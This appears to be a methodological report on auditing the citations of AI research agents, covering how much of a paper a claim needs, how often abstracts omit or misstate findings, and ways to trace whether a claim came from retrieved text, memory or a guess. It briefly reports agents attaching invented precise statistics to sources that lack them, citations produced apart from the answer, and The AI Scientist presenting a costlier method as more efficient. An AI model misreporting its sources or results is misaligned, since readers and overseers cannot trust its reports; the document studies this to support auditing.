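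Downloading the page later does not reliably show what the agent received. The page may have changed, or the agent may have received a cached, shortened or filtered copy. The auditor's university may also subscribe to a journal that showed the agent only a login page, and the new download would then overstate the agent's access.

Saved text also helps auditors identify duplicates, since long identical passages suggest that two addresses hold the same paper. It lets a second auditor check the first one's labels or apply new definitions without rerunning the agent, which might search for different things and open different pages the second time.

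The text takes up little space. The agent in *CITECHOICE* could make at most 15 searches per question, so the page text in its results could not exceed

15 searches × 5 results × 10,000 characters = 750,000 characters

This is less than a megabyte of plain English text. The researchers archived every prompt, request and response, including retries. For other agents, the record should also include the time of each event, the URL before and after any redirect, and the version and settings of each tool. The same fetch can return a whole page under one setting and a shortened or filtered version under another.

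## Which claims need more than an abstract

The access needed for a claim is the lowest access level whose text is enough to support it. It depends only on the claim and the source, so an auditor can work it out without the agent's log. Suppose a report cites a trial of melatonin in night-shift workers. The paper's title may be enough to support a statement about who took part, but a statement that a fifth of the workers stopped taking the tablets probably needs the results section.

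This table shows where eight kinds of claim about a research paper usually find their support:

| Claim | Title | Snippet | Abstract | Access usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and study design | Usually | Usually | Yes | Title or abstract |
| Headline result | Sometimes | Often | Usually | Abstract |
| Effect size with its interval | No | Sometimes | Depends on the field | Abstract or part of the body |
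| Procedure | No | Rarely | In outline | Part of the body |
| Subgroup result | Rarely | Rarely | A selection | Part of the body |
| Harms | Rarely | Rarely | Often missing | Part of the body |
| Dropout | No | Rarely | Often missing | Part of the body |
| Limitations | No | Rarely | Rarely | Part of the body |

The snippet column applies to queries about the paper's general topic, because a more specific query can return the exact sentence needed to support a claim.

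A claim that something is missing from a paper needs the most access. "The trial did not report side effects" needs the full text and any appendices, because side effects could appear anywhere in them. An agent that has only the abstract can say only that the abstract does not mention them.

### What abstracts usually contain

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers score abstracts against checklists of what they should contain, such as CONSORT-A for randomized trials and PRISMA-A for systematic reviews. In *Do not make clinical decisions based on abstracts of healthcare research*, Nascimento, Ostelo and colleagues (2021) collected 27 studies that had used these checklists to score the abstracts of 5,194 trials and 866 systematic reviews in total. The average share of items that abstracts fully reported ranged from 28% to 73% across studies.

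**Topic and study design.** Titles are usually accurate but incomplete. In *Reporting quality of abstracts and inconsistencies with full text articles*, Kamel and El-Sobky (2023) examined 55 articles about treatments in children's orthopedics. They found no misleading titles, but 60% omitted at least one of the population, condition, treatment or length of follow-up, with follow-up by far the most common omission. In *Assessing the reporting quality of adult neuro-oncology protocols, abstracts, and trials*, which covers 36 trial abstracts, 80.5% of the titles identified the trial as randomized.

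**Headline result.** Interventions and conclusions were among the items that trial abstracts reported most often, with rates above 90% in many of the studies Nascimento and colleagues collected. But *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract* (2025) cites a survey in which 33% of 146 abstracts of meta-analyses on gum disease did not even give the direction of the evidence.

**An abstract may give an effect size without its interval.** All 36 neuro-oncology abstracts gave an effect size and its precision, but in Nascimento and colleagues' review, none of 129 abstracts of laser medicine trials fully reported the result for the primary outcome, the measure that a trial's designers chose in advance as the most important. The auditor therefore has to check each abstract. If it gives a difference between two groups without an interval, it supports only part of a claim that includes both.

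Abstracts tend to name the type of study without explaining how researchers carried it out. Only 38.9% of the neuro-oncology abstracts described how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and 27.8% gave information on blinding (keeping patients or staff unaware of who received which treatment). *Reporting Quality of the Abstracts for Randomized Controlled Trials in Pediatric Dentistry* found that just 2% of abstracts covered randomization adequately.

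A comparison outside medicine also suggests that abstracts omit details found in the full text. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) searched 347,522 papers for AI methods and found them in 7.6% of the full texts but only 2.1% of the abstracts. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers did not measure false positives and doubt that the full-text figure reflects AI use in general.

**Subgroup result.** Kamel and El-Sobky did not count subgroup results but did count other secondary findings. In 49% of the articles, the full text reported correlations that the abstract left out, and in 33% it reported additional outcome measures. When an abstract does include a subgroup result, the authors may have picked it because it was favorable. The abstract can therefore support the claim without showing how many other subgroups they tested.

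**Harms.** Complications were missing from 38% of the orthopedic abstracts, and only 4% of the pediatric dentistry abstracts covered harms adequately. Even the full text may not be enough. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, describes a review of 133 trial reports from 2006 and 2007. Adverse events were mentioned in 89% of the reports, but 27% had no information on severe events and 48% had none on patients who withdrew because of adverse events.

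**Dropout.** Calculating dropout requires the number of people who entered the trial and the number who finished it or whose data the researchers analyzed. Nascimento and colleagues found that the number analyzed was among the items most often missing from trial abstracts.

**Limitations.** Abstracts of systematic reviews commonly omitted the strengths and limitations of the evidence and the risk of bias in the reviewed studies. An agent that has read only the abstract will usually have to infer the limitations or leave them out.

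### How often abstracts differ from their articles

Leaving out a detail is normal in a summary of a few hundred words. It is more serious if an abstract gives a figure that differs from the one in the article or isn't in the article at all.

Li, Abbade and colleagues (2017), in *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*, found 17 studies of such inconsistencies in biomedical research. The median rate of inconsistency was 39%. However, 11 of the 17 studies compared conference abstracts with articles that appeared later, often after the researchers had collected more data. That median is therefore a poor guide to the abstract at the top of a journal article, which is what an agent usually reads. The other six studies compared abstracts with their own articles:

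| First author and year | Field | Abstracts | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitkin, 1999 | General medicine | 264 | 18% to 68%, depending on the journal, had data that differed from the article or were not in it |
| Harris, 2002 | Psychology | 400 | 13% had information or claims that differed from the article or were not in it |
| Ward, 2004 | Pharmacy | 243 | 25% had data that were not in the article, and 25% had inaccurate figures |
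| Boutron, 2010 | Trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes | 72 | 58% had conclusions that presented the results too favorably |
| Ochodo, 2013 | Diagnostic tests | 126 | 23% were overly optimistic |
| Lehmen, 2014 | Spine surgery | 40 | 75% had inconsistent or unsupported data, or left out relevant negative results |

Nascimento and colleagues excluded conference abstracts from their more recent review. They found 22 studies of consistency between abstracts and full texts, covering 2,025 trials and 551 systematic reviews, and reported that between 7% and 98% of abstracts were inconsistent. This range is hard to interpret because the studies counted different things. The 7% is the share of rheumatology abstracts whose conclusions did not match the article, while the 98% is the share of abstracts on low back pain with at least one instance of spin. Spin means presenting results more favorably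 than they justify.

Some of the percentages in between come from a faulty conversion. When a study gave only an odds ratio (OR), Nascimento and colleagues calculated the share of inconsistent abstracts as

OR / (1 + OR)

In one study of surgical trials, outcomes in abstracts had three times the odds of being statistically significant as outcomes in the full text. This odds ratio compares two sets of outcomes, so it cannot give the share of abstracts with a mistake. The formula that converts it into 75% inconsistent abstracts would also give 50% for an odds ratio of 1, which means no difference.

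Kamel and El-Sobky report each kind of problem separately, which makes their figures easier to use. Patient numbers or other demographic figures differed between abstract and article in six of 55 cases (11%). The article did not fully justify the abstract's conclusions in nine of 51 cases (18%). The sample is small and covers only three journals in one specialty.

Automatic scoring allows much larger samples but is less precise. *Less is More* (Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas, 2026) scored 10,000 biomedical abstracts against the text of their articles. One of its four measures, FineSurE, uses a language model to check each sentence for errors. It scored 5,775 abstracts, with a mean faithfulness of 0.85 out of 1, and the lowest tenth scored below 0.67. The researchers had removed tables and figures from the articles, so a correct number that appeared only in a table could look unsupported.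 The four measures also agreed only partly. The scores suggest that abstracts vary in quality, but they do not give a reliable error rate.

Several studies have measured spin within a single specialty. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) found it in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%) of allergy and immunology trials with statistically nonsignificant primary outcomes. *Spin in Abstracts of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses of Melanoma Therapies* found it in about a third of abstracts. *Spin in dental publications*, a review of 13 studies, reported rates from 30% to 86%.

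A language model may also get a different impression of a paper's certainty from its abstract than from its discussion. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, gave GPT-OSS-120B the full text of articles from eight journals and had it rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The model gave complete ratings for 14,149 articles. In six of the journals, the average rating was lowest for the discussion. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

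Thelwall concludes that a model with access only to abstracts may express too much confidence in the findings. The study tested one model on one publisher's journals, and the model rated all three sections in a single answer, so the ratings may have influenced one another. The study also did not test what the model would write from the abstract alone.

### When a claim matches the abstract but misreports the paper

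These studies show that a research agent can describe an abstract accurately and still misreport the paper. Suppose a trial's abstract reports 43 patients but its results table reports 34. An agent that reads only the abstract will write 43 and have no way to notice the mistake. A support check will catch it only if it compares the claim with the full text rather than the abstract.

Abstracts can also mislead by omission. The melanoma study describes a review by Verma and colleagues of drug treatments for patients whose melanoma was likely to return. The review's four primary outcomes were overall survival, survival without recurrence, adverse effects and quality of life, but its abstract mentioned only overall survival. An agent could summarize this abstract accurately, and a reader still would not learn that the review covered adverse effects.

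The wording of a claim affects how much of the paper is needed to support it. "The authors conclude that the treatment works" needs only the abstract, if the abstract states this conclusion. "The trial showed that the treatment works" also needs the results section, because it is a claim about the evidence. Auditors who use the abstract to check both kinds of claim should note that they have checked the second only against the authors' summary.

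Spin can appear in the full text as well as the abstract, since the same authors wrote both. Nascimento and colleagues report that in the Boutron study, 68% of abstracts and 61% of full texts had spin in at least one section. *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses*, which covers reviews of root canal treatment, found spin in 12 abstracts and 10 full texts. But the full text normally contains the numbers behind a conclusion, so an agent or auditor can check the conclusion against them.

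### Checking the abstract first

Fetching every cited paper is slow, and many claims need only the abstract. An auditor can save time by checking the abstract first and fetching the full text only if the abstract doesn't settle the claim. Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, built a support check that works this way. It takes a claim and its citation, then follows these steps:

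1. A language model extracts the DOI, arXiv identifier, web address and title from the citation. The program uses these to find the abstract in scholarly databases.
2. GPT-5.4 reads the claim and the abstract, and answers "supports", "contradicts" or "not enough information".
3. If the answer is "supports" or "contradicts", the program stops.
4. Otherwise, the program looks for the full text at the cited address, on arXiv and in open-access collections, and finally through a web search.
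5. It divides the text into passages and selects up to two that are closest in meaning to the claim.
6. GPT-4 reads these passages together with the abstract and gives the final answer.

In symbols, let *c* be the claim, *e_a* the abstract and *e_p* the selected passages. With *f_a* as GPT-5.4's answer and *f_p* as GPT-4's, the verdict is

f_a(c, e_a), if this is "supports" or "contradicts"

f_p(c, e_p), otherwise

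The researchers chose GPT-5.4 for the first stage because it was cautious. On 565 claims they used to design the system, it answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims labeled as supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred the other way, answering "supports" for 34% of the claims that the abstract could not settle, which would end many checks too early.

The final test used 91 claims from SCitance, a set of sentences in which scientists cite other papers. Its creators had made the false claims by using GPT-3.5 to negate real sentences. The two stages performed as follows:

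| Stage | Claims settled | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 61 (67%) | 57 | 4 |
| Full text | 30 (33%) | 22 | 8 |

In the full-text stage, the system reached the correct verdict on 13 claims that the first stage had left open, and it correctly left nine others open. It wrongly left one claim open and gave the wrong verdict on seven.

Overall, 79 of the 91 answers were correct, or about 87%. Sadeghi and colleagues report a micro-F1 score of 86.7, which equals accuracy when each claim gets exactly one label. GPT-4 was the best model that used only abstracts, scoring 82.2. The difference is about four claims, too few to establish a clear advantage. Full text also didn't help every model. GPT-4's score fell slightly, to 81.3, when it handled both stages.

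The test is a poor measure of what full text adds, because the correct labels came from abstracts. If an abstract did not settle a claim, the correct label was "not enough information", even if the body of the paper supported the claim. So some of the seven verdicts marked wrong may be right about the paper. The 13 corrections are also ambiguous, because their labels imply that the abstract was enough to settle the claim. The second stage may have made up for GPT-5.4's caution rather than found evidence missing from the abstract.

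Sadeghi and colleagues also measured how many of the 412 papers cited in SCitance their program could retrieve:

| What the program retrieved | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 333 | 80.8% |
| Abstract only | 74 | 18.0% |
| Neither | 5 | 1.2% |

The free archive PubMed Central supplied 253 of the full texts, and web searches by a language model found the other 80. The program accepted any document of at least 1,500 characters, except correction and retraction notices. Because 1,500 characters is about 250 words, the length of an ordinary abstract, some of the 333 documents may not have been full papers.

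Coverage may also be much lower for other sets of papers. *Affinage* (2026), which describes a system that summarizes research on genes, reports that the full text could be retrieved for only about 46% of the papers the system cited.

### When the abstract does not mention the claim

An auditor who can't get the full text may find that the abstract neither supports nor contradicts a claim. Sun and Peng (2026) encountered many such cases in *MagTrace* when they tested an agent that searches the scientific literature for a material's magnetic order, which is the directions its magnetic moments point and how that pattern repeats.

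Sun and Peng ran the agent six times on each of 18 materials. They also tested the same model with the abstracts from a single search, and without any sources. Another language model compared each claim with the cited paper's abstract, even when the full text was free, so that the check would be equally strict for free and paywalled papers.

| What the model could use | Citations with an abstract | Contradicted by the abstract |
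|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches and full text | 550 | 36 (7%) |
| Abstracts from one search | 1,274 | 65 (5%) |
| Model memory only | 122 | 21 (17%) |

In both setups with search, most abstracts supported the claim. The others more often failed to address the claim than contradicted it, so a study that counted every unsupported citation as an error would misclassify most of these cases.

A full description of magnetic order includes the propagation vector, which specifies how the magnetic pattern repeats through the crystal. When the model had only abstracts, it left this vector out of 85% of the orders it reported, compared with 50% when it could also search repeatedly and read full papers. Many abstracts probably name the type of order without giving the vector. If so, those abstracts could not confirm a correct claim about the vector.

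In Sun and Peng's scoring, a citation with a working DOI earns 1.0 if the abstract supports the claim and 0.8 if the abstract doesn't address it. If the abstract contradicts the claim, the whole order gets a citation score of zero.

A short calculation shows how much a missing mention should affect an auditor's judgment. Let *r* be the share of abstracts that would include the information if the claim were correct. A correct claim is then missing from the abstract with probability 1 − *r*. For an incorrect claim, this probability can be at most 1. So if the abstract does not mention the claim, the odds that the claim is wrong rise by a factor of at most

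1 / (1 − r)

For harms, the 4% rate in pediatric dentistry gives a factor of 1.04, so a missing mention is almost no evidence of error. For the method of assigning patients to treatments, the 38.9% rate in neuro-oncology gives a factor of about 1.6. If 95% of abstracts in a field give the headline result, the factor can be as high as 20, so an abstract that omits the supposed headline result is a real warning, and the agent may have cited the wrong paper.

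A claim that contradicts the abstract is stronger evidence of error than one that is missing from it, but it isn't conclusive. An agent that read the results section may have reported the correct number from a paper whose abstract has the wrong one. An auditor who reads only the abstract would then count a correct claim as an error.

Checking claims against abstracts can also be too lenient. Sun and Peng note that a claim can pass even if the full text contradicts it. They labeled 31 difficult cases by hand and found that the judging model was wrong on eight. Most often, it accepted a claim about a specific magnetic pattern when the abstract described the pattern too generally to support the claim.

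### Recording what the auditor could read

The auditor should therefore record beside each verdict how much of the paper they could access, because "supported by the abstract" and "supported by the full text" are different results. If a claim needs the results section and the auditor has only the abstract, the verdict should be "not checked", unless the abstract settles the claim. If the trace contains the text of a paper that the auditor cannot open, the auditor should use that text.

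The choice of label can greatly change the reported error rate. Suppose every claim in a report is correct and each one needs the body of a different paper. An auditor who counted a claim as an error whenever the full text was unavailable would report an error rate of about 19% with the coverage Sadeghi and colleagues achieved, and about 54% with the coverage in *Affinage*.

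## Deciding which text a claim came from

Matching a report's links to the log shows how much of each source the agent received. But a report may make several claims about the same source, and some may need more text to support them than the agent received, so an auditor has to check each claim against the text the agent received.

### The rule for a single claim

The auditor splits the report into claims. For each claim, the auditor collects the title, snippets, abstract and body text that the agent had received from the cited source by the time it wrote the claim. The auditor tests these texts in that order and records the first level that supports the claim. With *t₁* to *t₄* as the four kinds of text from source *s*,

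access needed (c, s) = the lowest level k at which t₁ ∪ … ∪ t_k supports c

The formula joins the texts because a claim may need more than one. For example, a title may name the group a trial studied while the abstract gives the size of the effect.

If none of the text the agent received from the paper supports the claim, the auditor checks the rest of the paper. If the support is in a part the agent never received, the claim required more access than the agent had, and the text it received cannot account for the claim. If nothing in the paper supports the claim, the claim also fails the support check.

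If a snippet contains a sentence from the results section that supports the claim, the auditor records "snippet", even though most agents would need the full text to make the same claim.

The result also depends on how the auditor splits the report. Hirsch and colleagues test whole sentences, which suits reports that cite sentence by sentence. But if a sentence combines an effect from the abstract with an unsupported dropout rate, the whole sentence fails. Sang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAtlas*, split answers into smaller units, such as names, dates and numbers, but small units can lose their meaning. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a citation attached to the single word "tallest" in a sentence about penguins. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer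 from.) The auditor should write out the full claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, before testing it.

### Two ways to test the text

The simplest test is to search the received text for the claim's numbers, names and distinctive phrases. It is fast, and two auditors will get the same result. It misses paraphrases, rounded figures and calculations, however. Suppose a report says that 31% of participants dropped out of a trial, and the abstract says that 120 people entered and 83 finished. The abstract supports the claim, since

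(120 − 83) / 120 = 30.8%

but a search for "31" finds nothing. The search can also find a match that means something else, such as 31 as the participants' average age, so the auditor has to read the sentence around each match.

The other test is entailment, in which a language model judges whether the text supports the claim. Hirsch and colleagues break this into steps:

1. A model copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence, even partly.
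2. A program checks that each passage appears word for word in those inputs.
3. A model judges whether the passages together support the whole sentence.
4. If either check fails, the model tries again with a note about what went wrong.

If the model finds no passages, or the passages support only part of the sentence, the method labels the sentence a hallucination. If the model uses up its retries because its passages keep failing the checks, the researchers leave the sentence out of their results.

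Entailment can match paraphrased claims but makes other mistakes. The passages the method found agreed with human annotators' judgments on 75% of the relevant sentences. Such mistakes matter more for an access audit than for a support check, because the passage's location determines the access level. If the model picks a sentence from the body when the abstract has an equally good one, the auditor will record too high a level.

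Models also mistake documents on the same topic as a claim for documents that support it. In *CITECHOICE*, a model judged which documents supported particular facts, and its verdict counted only if it supplied an exact quotation from the document. Even so, a person who reviewed 113 pairs of documents that supposedly supported the same fact found that ten pairs were only about the same subject. A judging model that could state the fact without the document may also accept a passage that only hints at it.

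Exact matching is better for numbers and names, and entailment is better for statements in prose. If the two tests disagree, the auditor should read the passage.

### An invented trial

In this invented example, the abstract of a paper titled "Melatonin for night-shift workers: a randomized trial" reports that melatonin improved a sleep score by 4.2 points compared with a placebo. The results section reports that 31% of participants dropped out, and no other part of the paper contains this figure or the numbers needed to calculate it.

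According to the log, the agent found the paper through a search and opened its public page, which returned only the title and abstract. Its report makes three claims and cites the paper for each:

| Claim | Access needed | Access reached | Can the text the agent saw account for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial was randomized | Title | Abstract | Yes |
| Melatonin improved the sleep score by 4.2 points | Abstract | Abstract | Yes |
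| 31% of participants dropped out | Part of the body | Abstract | No |

All three claims would pass a support check against the full paper. A reader with access to the journal who followed the link would find the 31% and might reasonably assume the agent had found it there too.

The dropout figure must have come from somewhere else. It may have been in the user's question, which is easy to check. Otherwise there are three likely origins:

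- **Another source.** A review or news article in the log may describe the trial. The auditor can search all the other returned text for the figure, and for the numbers of people who entered and finished.
- **Model memory.** The paper, or something written about it, may have been in the model's training data.
- **A guess.** The model may have produced a figure that is typical of such trials.

Agents do make up figures of this kind. Hirsch and colleagues found that the orchestrator in TrajectoryKit repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. In the melatonin example, though, the figure is correct, which makes a guess less likely. A model guessing at random among the whole percentages from 11 to 40 would be right about 3% of the time.

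### How much a model can supply from memory

Models can answer many test questions without any sources. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), researchers put 3,869 questions to two models without retrieval. DeepSeek gave exactly the right answer to 36.65% and Qwen3-32B to 18.58%. The researchers chose Qwen3-32B because they wanted a model whose answers would depend on the evidence a search agent had collected.

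In an experiment in *DeepStress* (2026), all the relevant documents the agents received were wrong. The agents still answered many questions correctly on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles. They depended more on the documents for BrowseComp-Plus, which has harder questions. *DeepStress* recommends also giving the model each HotpotQA question without a search tool or documents, to see what it already knows.

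An auditor can do the same for a single claim by asking the model several times for the trial's dropout rate, without tools and without mentioning 31%. If the model keeps answering 31%, the figure plausibly came from memory. Varying answers would make memory less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because the abstract may have helped the model recall the figure during the original run. The benchmark results probably overstate how often claims about research papers come from memory, since models are more likely to remember facts from Wikipedia than one trial's dropout rate.

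Sang and colleagues' method counts model memory as a possible source. Their program turns an agent's log into a graph that links each search to the later searches and parts of the answer that use its results. Any part of the answer that the retrieved text doesn't support gets a link from a node called "prior knowledge". Against 100 human-drawn graphs, the program's links had an F1 score of 0.86, which combines the share of its links that were right with the share of the human links it found. Some correct answers relied on prior knowledge that the agent never verified.

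The node's name is more specific than the evidence supports. The program links a part of the answer to this node when it finds no other origin for it, so a lucky guess would get the same link as a remembered fact.

### When the text supports the claim

A claim may not have come from the text the agent received, even if that text supports it. Suppose the agent had opened the whole melatonin paper. The 4.2-point effect is in both the abstract and the results section, so the claim doesn't show that the agent used anything beyond the abstract. The auditor should record "full text" as the access reached but "abstract" as the access needed.

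A mistake in one version of a paper can help identify which version a claim came from. If the abstract and the results table give different patient numbers, and the agent repeats the abstract's number, that number probably came from the abstract. But it could have come from the model's memory of the abstract rather than from the copy in the log.

Different documents also often contain the same fact. Across 125 questions, *CITECHOICE* found at least 1,894 pairs of documents that came from the same search and supported the same fact. It then took one document from each of 113 pairs and gave the agent two versions of it, one in continuous prose and one with headings, lists or tables, keeping the rest of the log the same. On average, the agent cited the structured version 0.50 times more per answer, without increasing its total number of citations.

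In one case, two pages from the same publisher explained that a traveler's passport must be valid for six months. The agent cited the first page regardless of the second page's layout, but cited the second only when it had the structured layout. The two versions of the second page differed somewhat in wording but contained the same facts. A citation can therefore depend on a document's presentation, and an agent may cite one page for a fact it could equally have taken from another.

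Sang and colleagues' graphs hide this problem because the program keeps only the smallest set of searches that explains each part of the answer. This makes the graphs easier to read, but an auditor who wants to know where a claim could have come from should list every source that supports it.

### A census of exact matches

Liu and colleagues tried to trace evidence from sources into drafts without using a model to judge meaning. For 54 runs from an early part of their project, they compared everything each agent had retrieved with its first saved draft. They linked a retrieved item to the draft only if the draft contained the item's exact address or a word-for-word fragment of at least 20 characters from it.

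| Item | Linked | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 550 | 9,356 | 5.9% |
| Pages read | 112 | 310 | 36.1% |
| Units of the first drafts | 287 | 11,241 | 2.6% |

Pages that the agents had read were about six times as likely to have a link as search results were. The agents may have used the pages more, but a page also usually has more text than a search result, and so more chances of sharing a phrase with the draft.

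The links were weak evidence. Most of the shared fragments were short proper names, which often appeared in several retrieved items, so a match didn't identify one source. When the researchers required at least 40 characters, only 57 units of the drafts still had a match. Addresses didn't help either, because only six units contained one. The tasks were in Chinese, where 20 characters hold much more meaning than in English, so the rule may have missed some passages that agents copied closely.

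In September 2026 the researchers closed the census as insufficient for tracing how agents used evidence. They also warn that retrieval may have affected the drafts despite the lack of links, because an agent that understood a page and put its content in new words would leave no match.

### Correct answers with irrelevant citations

A citation can also pass an access audit and still provide no evidence for the answer. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that checked biomedical claims against a collection of abstracts. The agents, which used two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 3 4B, could search, read documents and answer "support", "refute" or "not enough information", citing particular sentences. The software checked that the agent had read every sentence it cited, so all the citations pointed to text that had reached the model.

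The researchers tested whether hardware faults could change an agent's evidence without changing its answer. They ran each agent with normal search scores and again with scores from a faulty graphics processor, which put different documents in the top ten results.

One claim was about how reactive oxygen species, a group of chemically active molecules, activate the protein FoxO3a when nerve cells die. With the normal scores, Gemma cited a sentence about these molecules and autophagy, the process by which cells break down their own parts. With the faulty scores, it cited one about how the molecules help cells sense the size of microbes. Neither sentence supports the claim, but Gemma returned the correct verdict, "support", both times.

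Yi and colleagues compared the two sets of scores on 27 combinations of a claim and a hardware fault, running each combination three times. With a more detailed prompt, Gemma changed what it read and cited in 15 comparisons, which came from five combinations and three claims. In all 15, it gave the correct verdict under both sets of scores but never cited the sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence.

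The correct verdicts could have come from model memory, from other sentences in the documents, or from a guess among three options. When the researchers removed all titles and abstracts under their original prompt, both models answered "not enough information" without citations in all 243 attempts. This suggests the models needed some text to commit to a verdict, but it doesn't show that the verdict came from the sentence they cited. The study selected combinations in which the faults had already changed the search results, so its counts can't be read as rates for ordinary use. Larger models may choose their evidence better.

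### How a citation can be separate from the answer

In one version of this problem, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, the model answers from memory and then looks for a document that appears to agree. They define a citation as faithful only if the source was among the retrieved documents, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

Researchers tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases that the model had given citations for, usually two to four tokens long, and added them to other documents without supporting context. They then asked the same questions again. When the model repeated the original phrase, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random, 57% if the model had previously considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had previously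 cited it for something else.

Citing a document because it contains a bare phrase like "Emperor penguin" suggests that the model was matching words. But the 57% applies to documents that the researchers had altered to attract citations. The paper's abstract could be misread as saying that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. The study also tested only one model.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model to see what triggers a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short factual questions, each once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how much the model's behavior changed:

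score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures how strongly the model favors starting a citation over ending the sentence after it has given the answer. A score of 1 means the copied values fully restored the behavior from the run with the relevant document.

The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. If the question asked for the capital of Uganda and the document contained the word "Uganda", early parts of the model marked the name as appearing in both. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. When the researchers increased the output of the relevant components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with little effect on whether its answers were correct.

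Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model can generate a citation by a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not trace how the model produced its answers or compare that with how it produced its citations. They also studied only one eight-billion-parameter model, mostly on questions with one document. Research agents use larger models and longer documents, and may work differently. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a citation as a record of where the model found a fact.

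### Removing or altering a source

An auditor who controls the agent and its tools can test whether a source affected the report. The auditor restarts the run just before the agent receives the source, removes or alters the source, and lets the agent continue. In the melatonin example, the auditor might change 4.2 to 6.7 in the abstract. If the new report gives 6.7, the agent took the figure from the abstract in the new run. If it still gives 4.2, the figure probably came from memory or another source.

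*Search-G1* (2026), which uses a similar test on search agents, advises caution in interpreting the results. If the answer stays the same, that is evidence that it depended only weakly on the altered fact. If the answer changes, the agent may have reasoned from the evidence, but it may also have copied whatever the text contained, or the alteration may have disrupted the run. A changed figure also doesn't rule out that the original figure came from memory, because a model that can recall 4.2 may still report 6.7 after reading it.

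Another difficulty is that the effect of deleting a source may not show how useful that source is by itself. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) ran a search agent on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, then deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search. They scored each deletion by its effect on the final answer, the next search and the number of steps. Across 23,322 observations, this score had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much the document alone helped a model answer the question.

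About 36% of the documents helped the agent's run without helping a model that read them alone. In one run, the agent had to find the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It found a page that gave her name, Linda Lingle, but not her party, and used the name in its next search to find the answer. Deleting the first page would change the answer, even though that page didn't contain it. In other cases, a document contained the answer but removing it changed nothing, because the agent already knew the answer. An auditor therefore needs to check both whether a source's text supports the claim and whether the claim disappears when the source is removed. A source that meets both conditions is a good candidate for the claim's origin.

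The auditor also has to remove the source from everything the agent has already read or written. In another experiment by Yi and colleagues, an agent used a file of predictions, some of them wrong, to decide which drug compounds to test for heart risks. Replacing the file with a correct one after the agent had read it fixed none of the 39 decisions that the errors had changed. Restoring the agent to its state before it read the file and then supplying correct predictions fixed all 39.

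Repeated runs can differ even when nothing has changed. *CITECHOICE* generated new final answers from 30 groups of unchanged logs, and in 15% of cases the agent switched between citing and not citing a given source. The auditor should therefore run both the original and the altered version several times. If a claim is missing from 15% of unchanged reruns, its absence from one altered run is weak evidence that the alteration had an effect, but it would be missing from three in a row by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

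Running these tests on dozens of claims is slow and expensive, so they are most useful for a few important ones. They show how the agent behaves in new runs, which is strong but indirect evidence of what it did in the original run.

### Links that a log does not contain

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that a better log of actions would not solve this problem. A log shows an agent's searches, the papers it retrieved and the code it ran, but not which passage supports each claim or how the agent chose between sources that disagreed. Rerunning the agent doesn't recover these choices, because the model may choose differently.

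They propose that agents build a provenance graph while they work. The graph has nodes for sources, reasoning steps and claims. Its links show whether one node supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a prerequisite for it, and each supporting link has a strength between 0 and 1. Each source node includes an excerpt, so the graph also preserves some of the text that the agent saw. An auditor can then calculate

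provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to sources / all claims

provenance soundness = citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough / all citations

In one example, an agent makes three claims about whether retrieval improves a model's accuracy. Only one of the three has a complete path, so coverage is 0.33.

Some developers object that timestamped logs are enough and take fewer resources to collect. Rasheed and colleagues reply with the case of The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. It reported that a new training method was more efficient, although its own results showed the method needed more computation. The logs showed what the system had run but not why it had treated the result as a success, and independent evaluators spent hours working this out by hand.

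This argument is convincing for logs that contain only actions. A trace that also keeps the returned text is more useful, because an auditor can check each claim against that text and add the missing links afterwards. A provenance graph would save much of that work. But if the agent writes the links itself, they have the same weakness as its citations, because the model may link to a passage that fits a claim it had already made from memory. The graph would then still score well on both measures.

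### Labels that a log can justify

Given these limits, an auditor should choose labels that describe what the log makes possible, without naming a single origin for the claim:

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Could have come from | Text that the agent received from the source before writing the claim is enough to support it |
| Cannot have come from | The log contains everything the agent received from the source, and none of it supports the claim |
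| Undetermined | Some of the text is missing or hidden, or it is unclear whether the text supports the claim |

The label "cannot have come from" applies only to the text of the source that the agent saw during the run. The melatonin trial's dropout figure gets this label, although the model may have learned it from the same paper in training. The auditor should check for paraphrases and simple calculations before using the label, since the text can support a figure of 31% without containing "31%".

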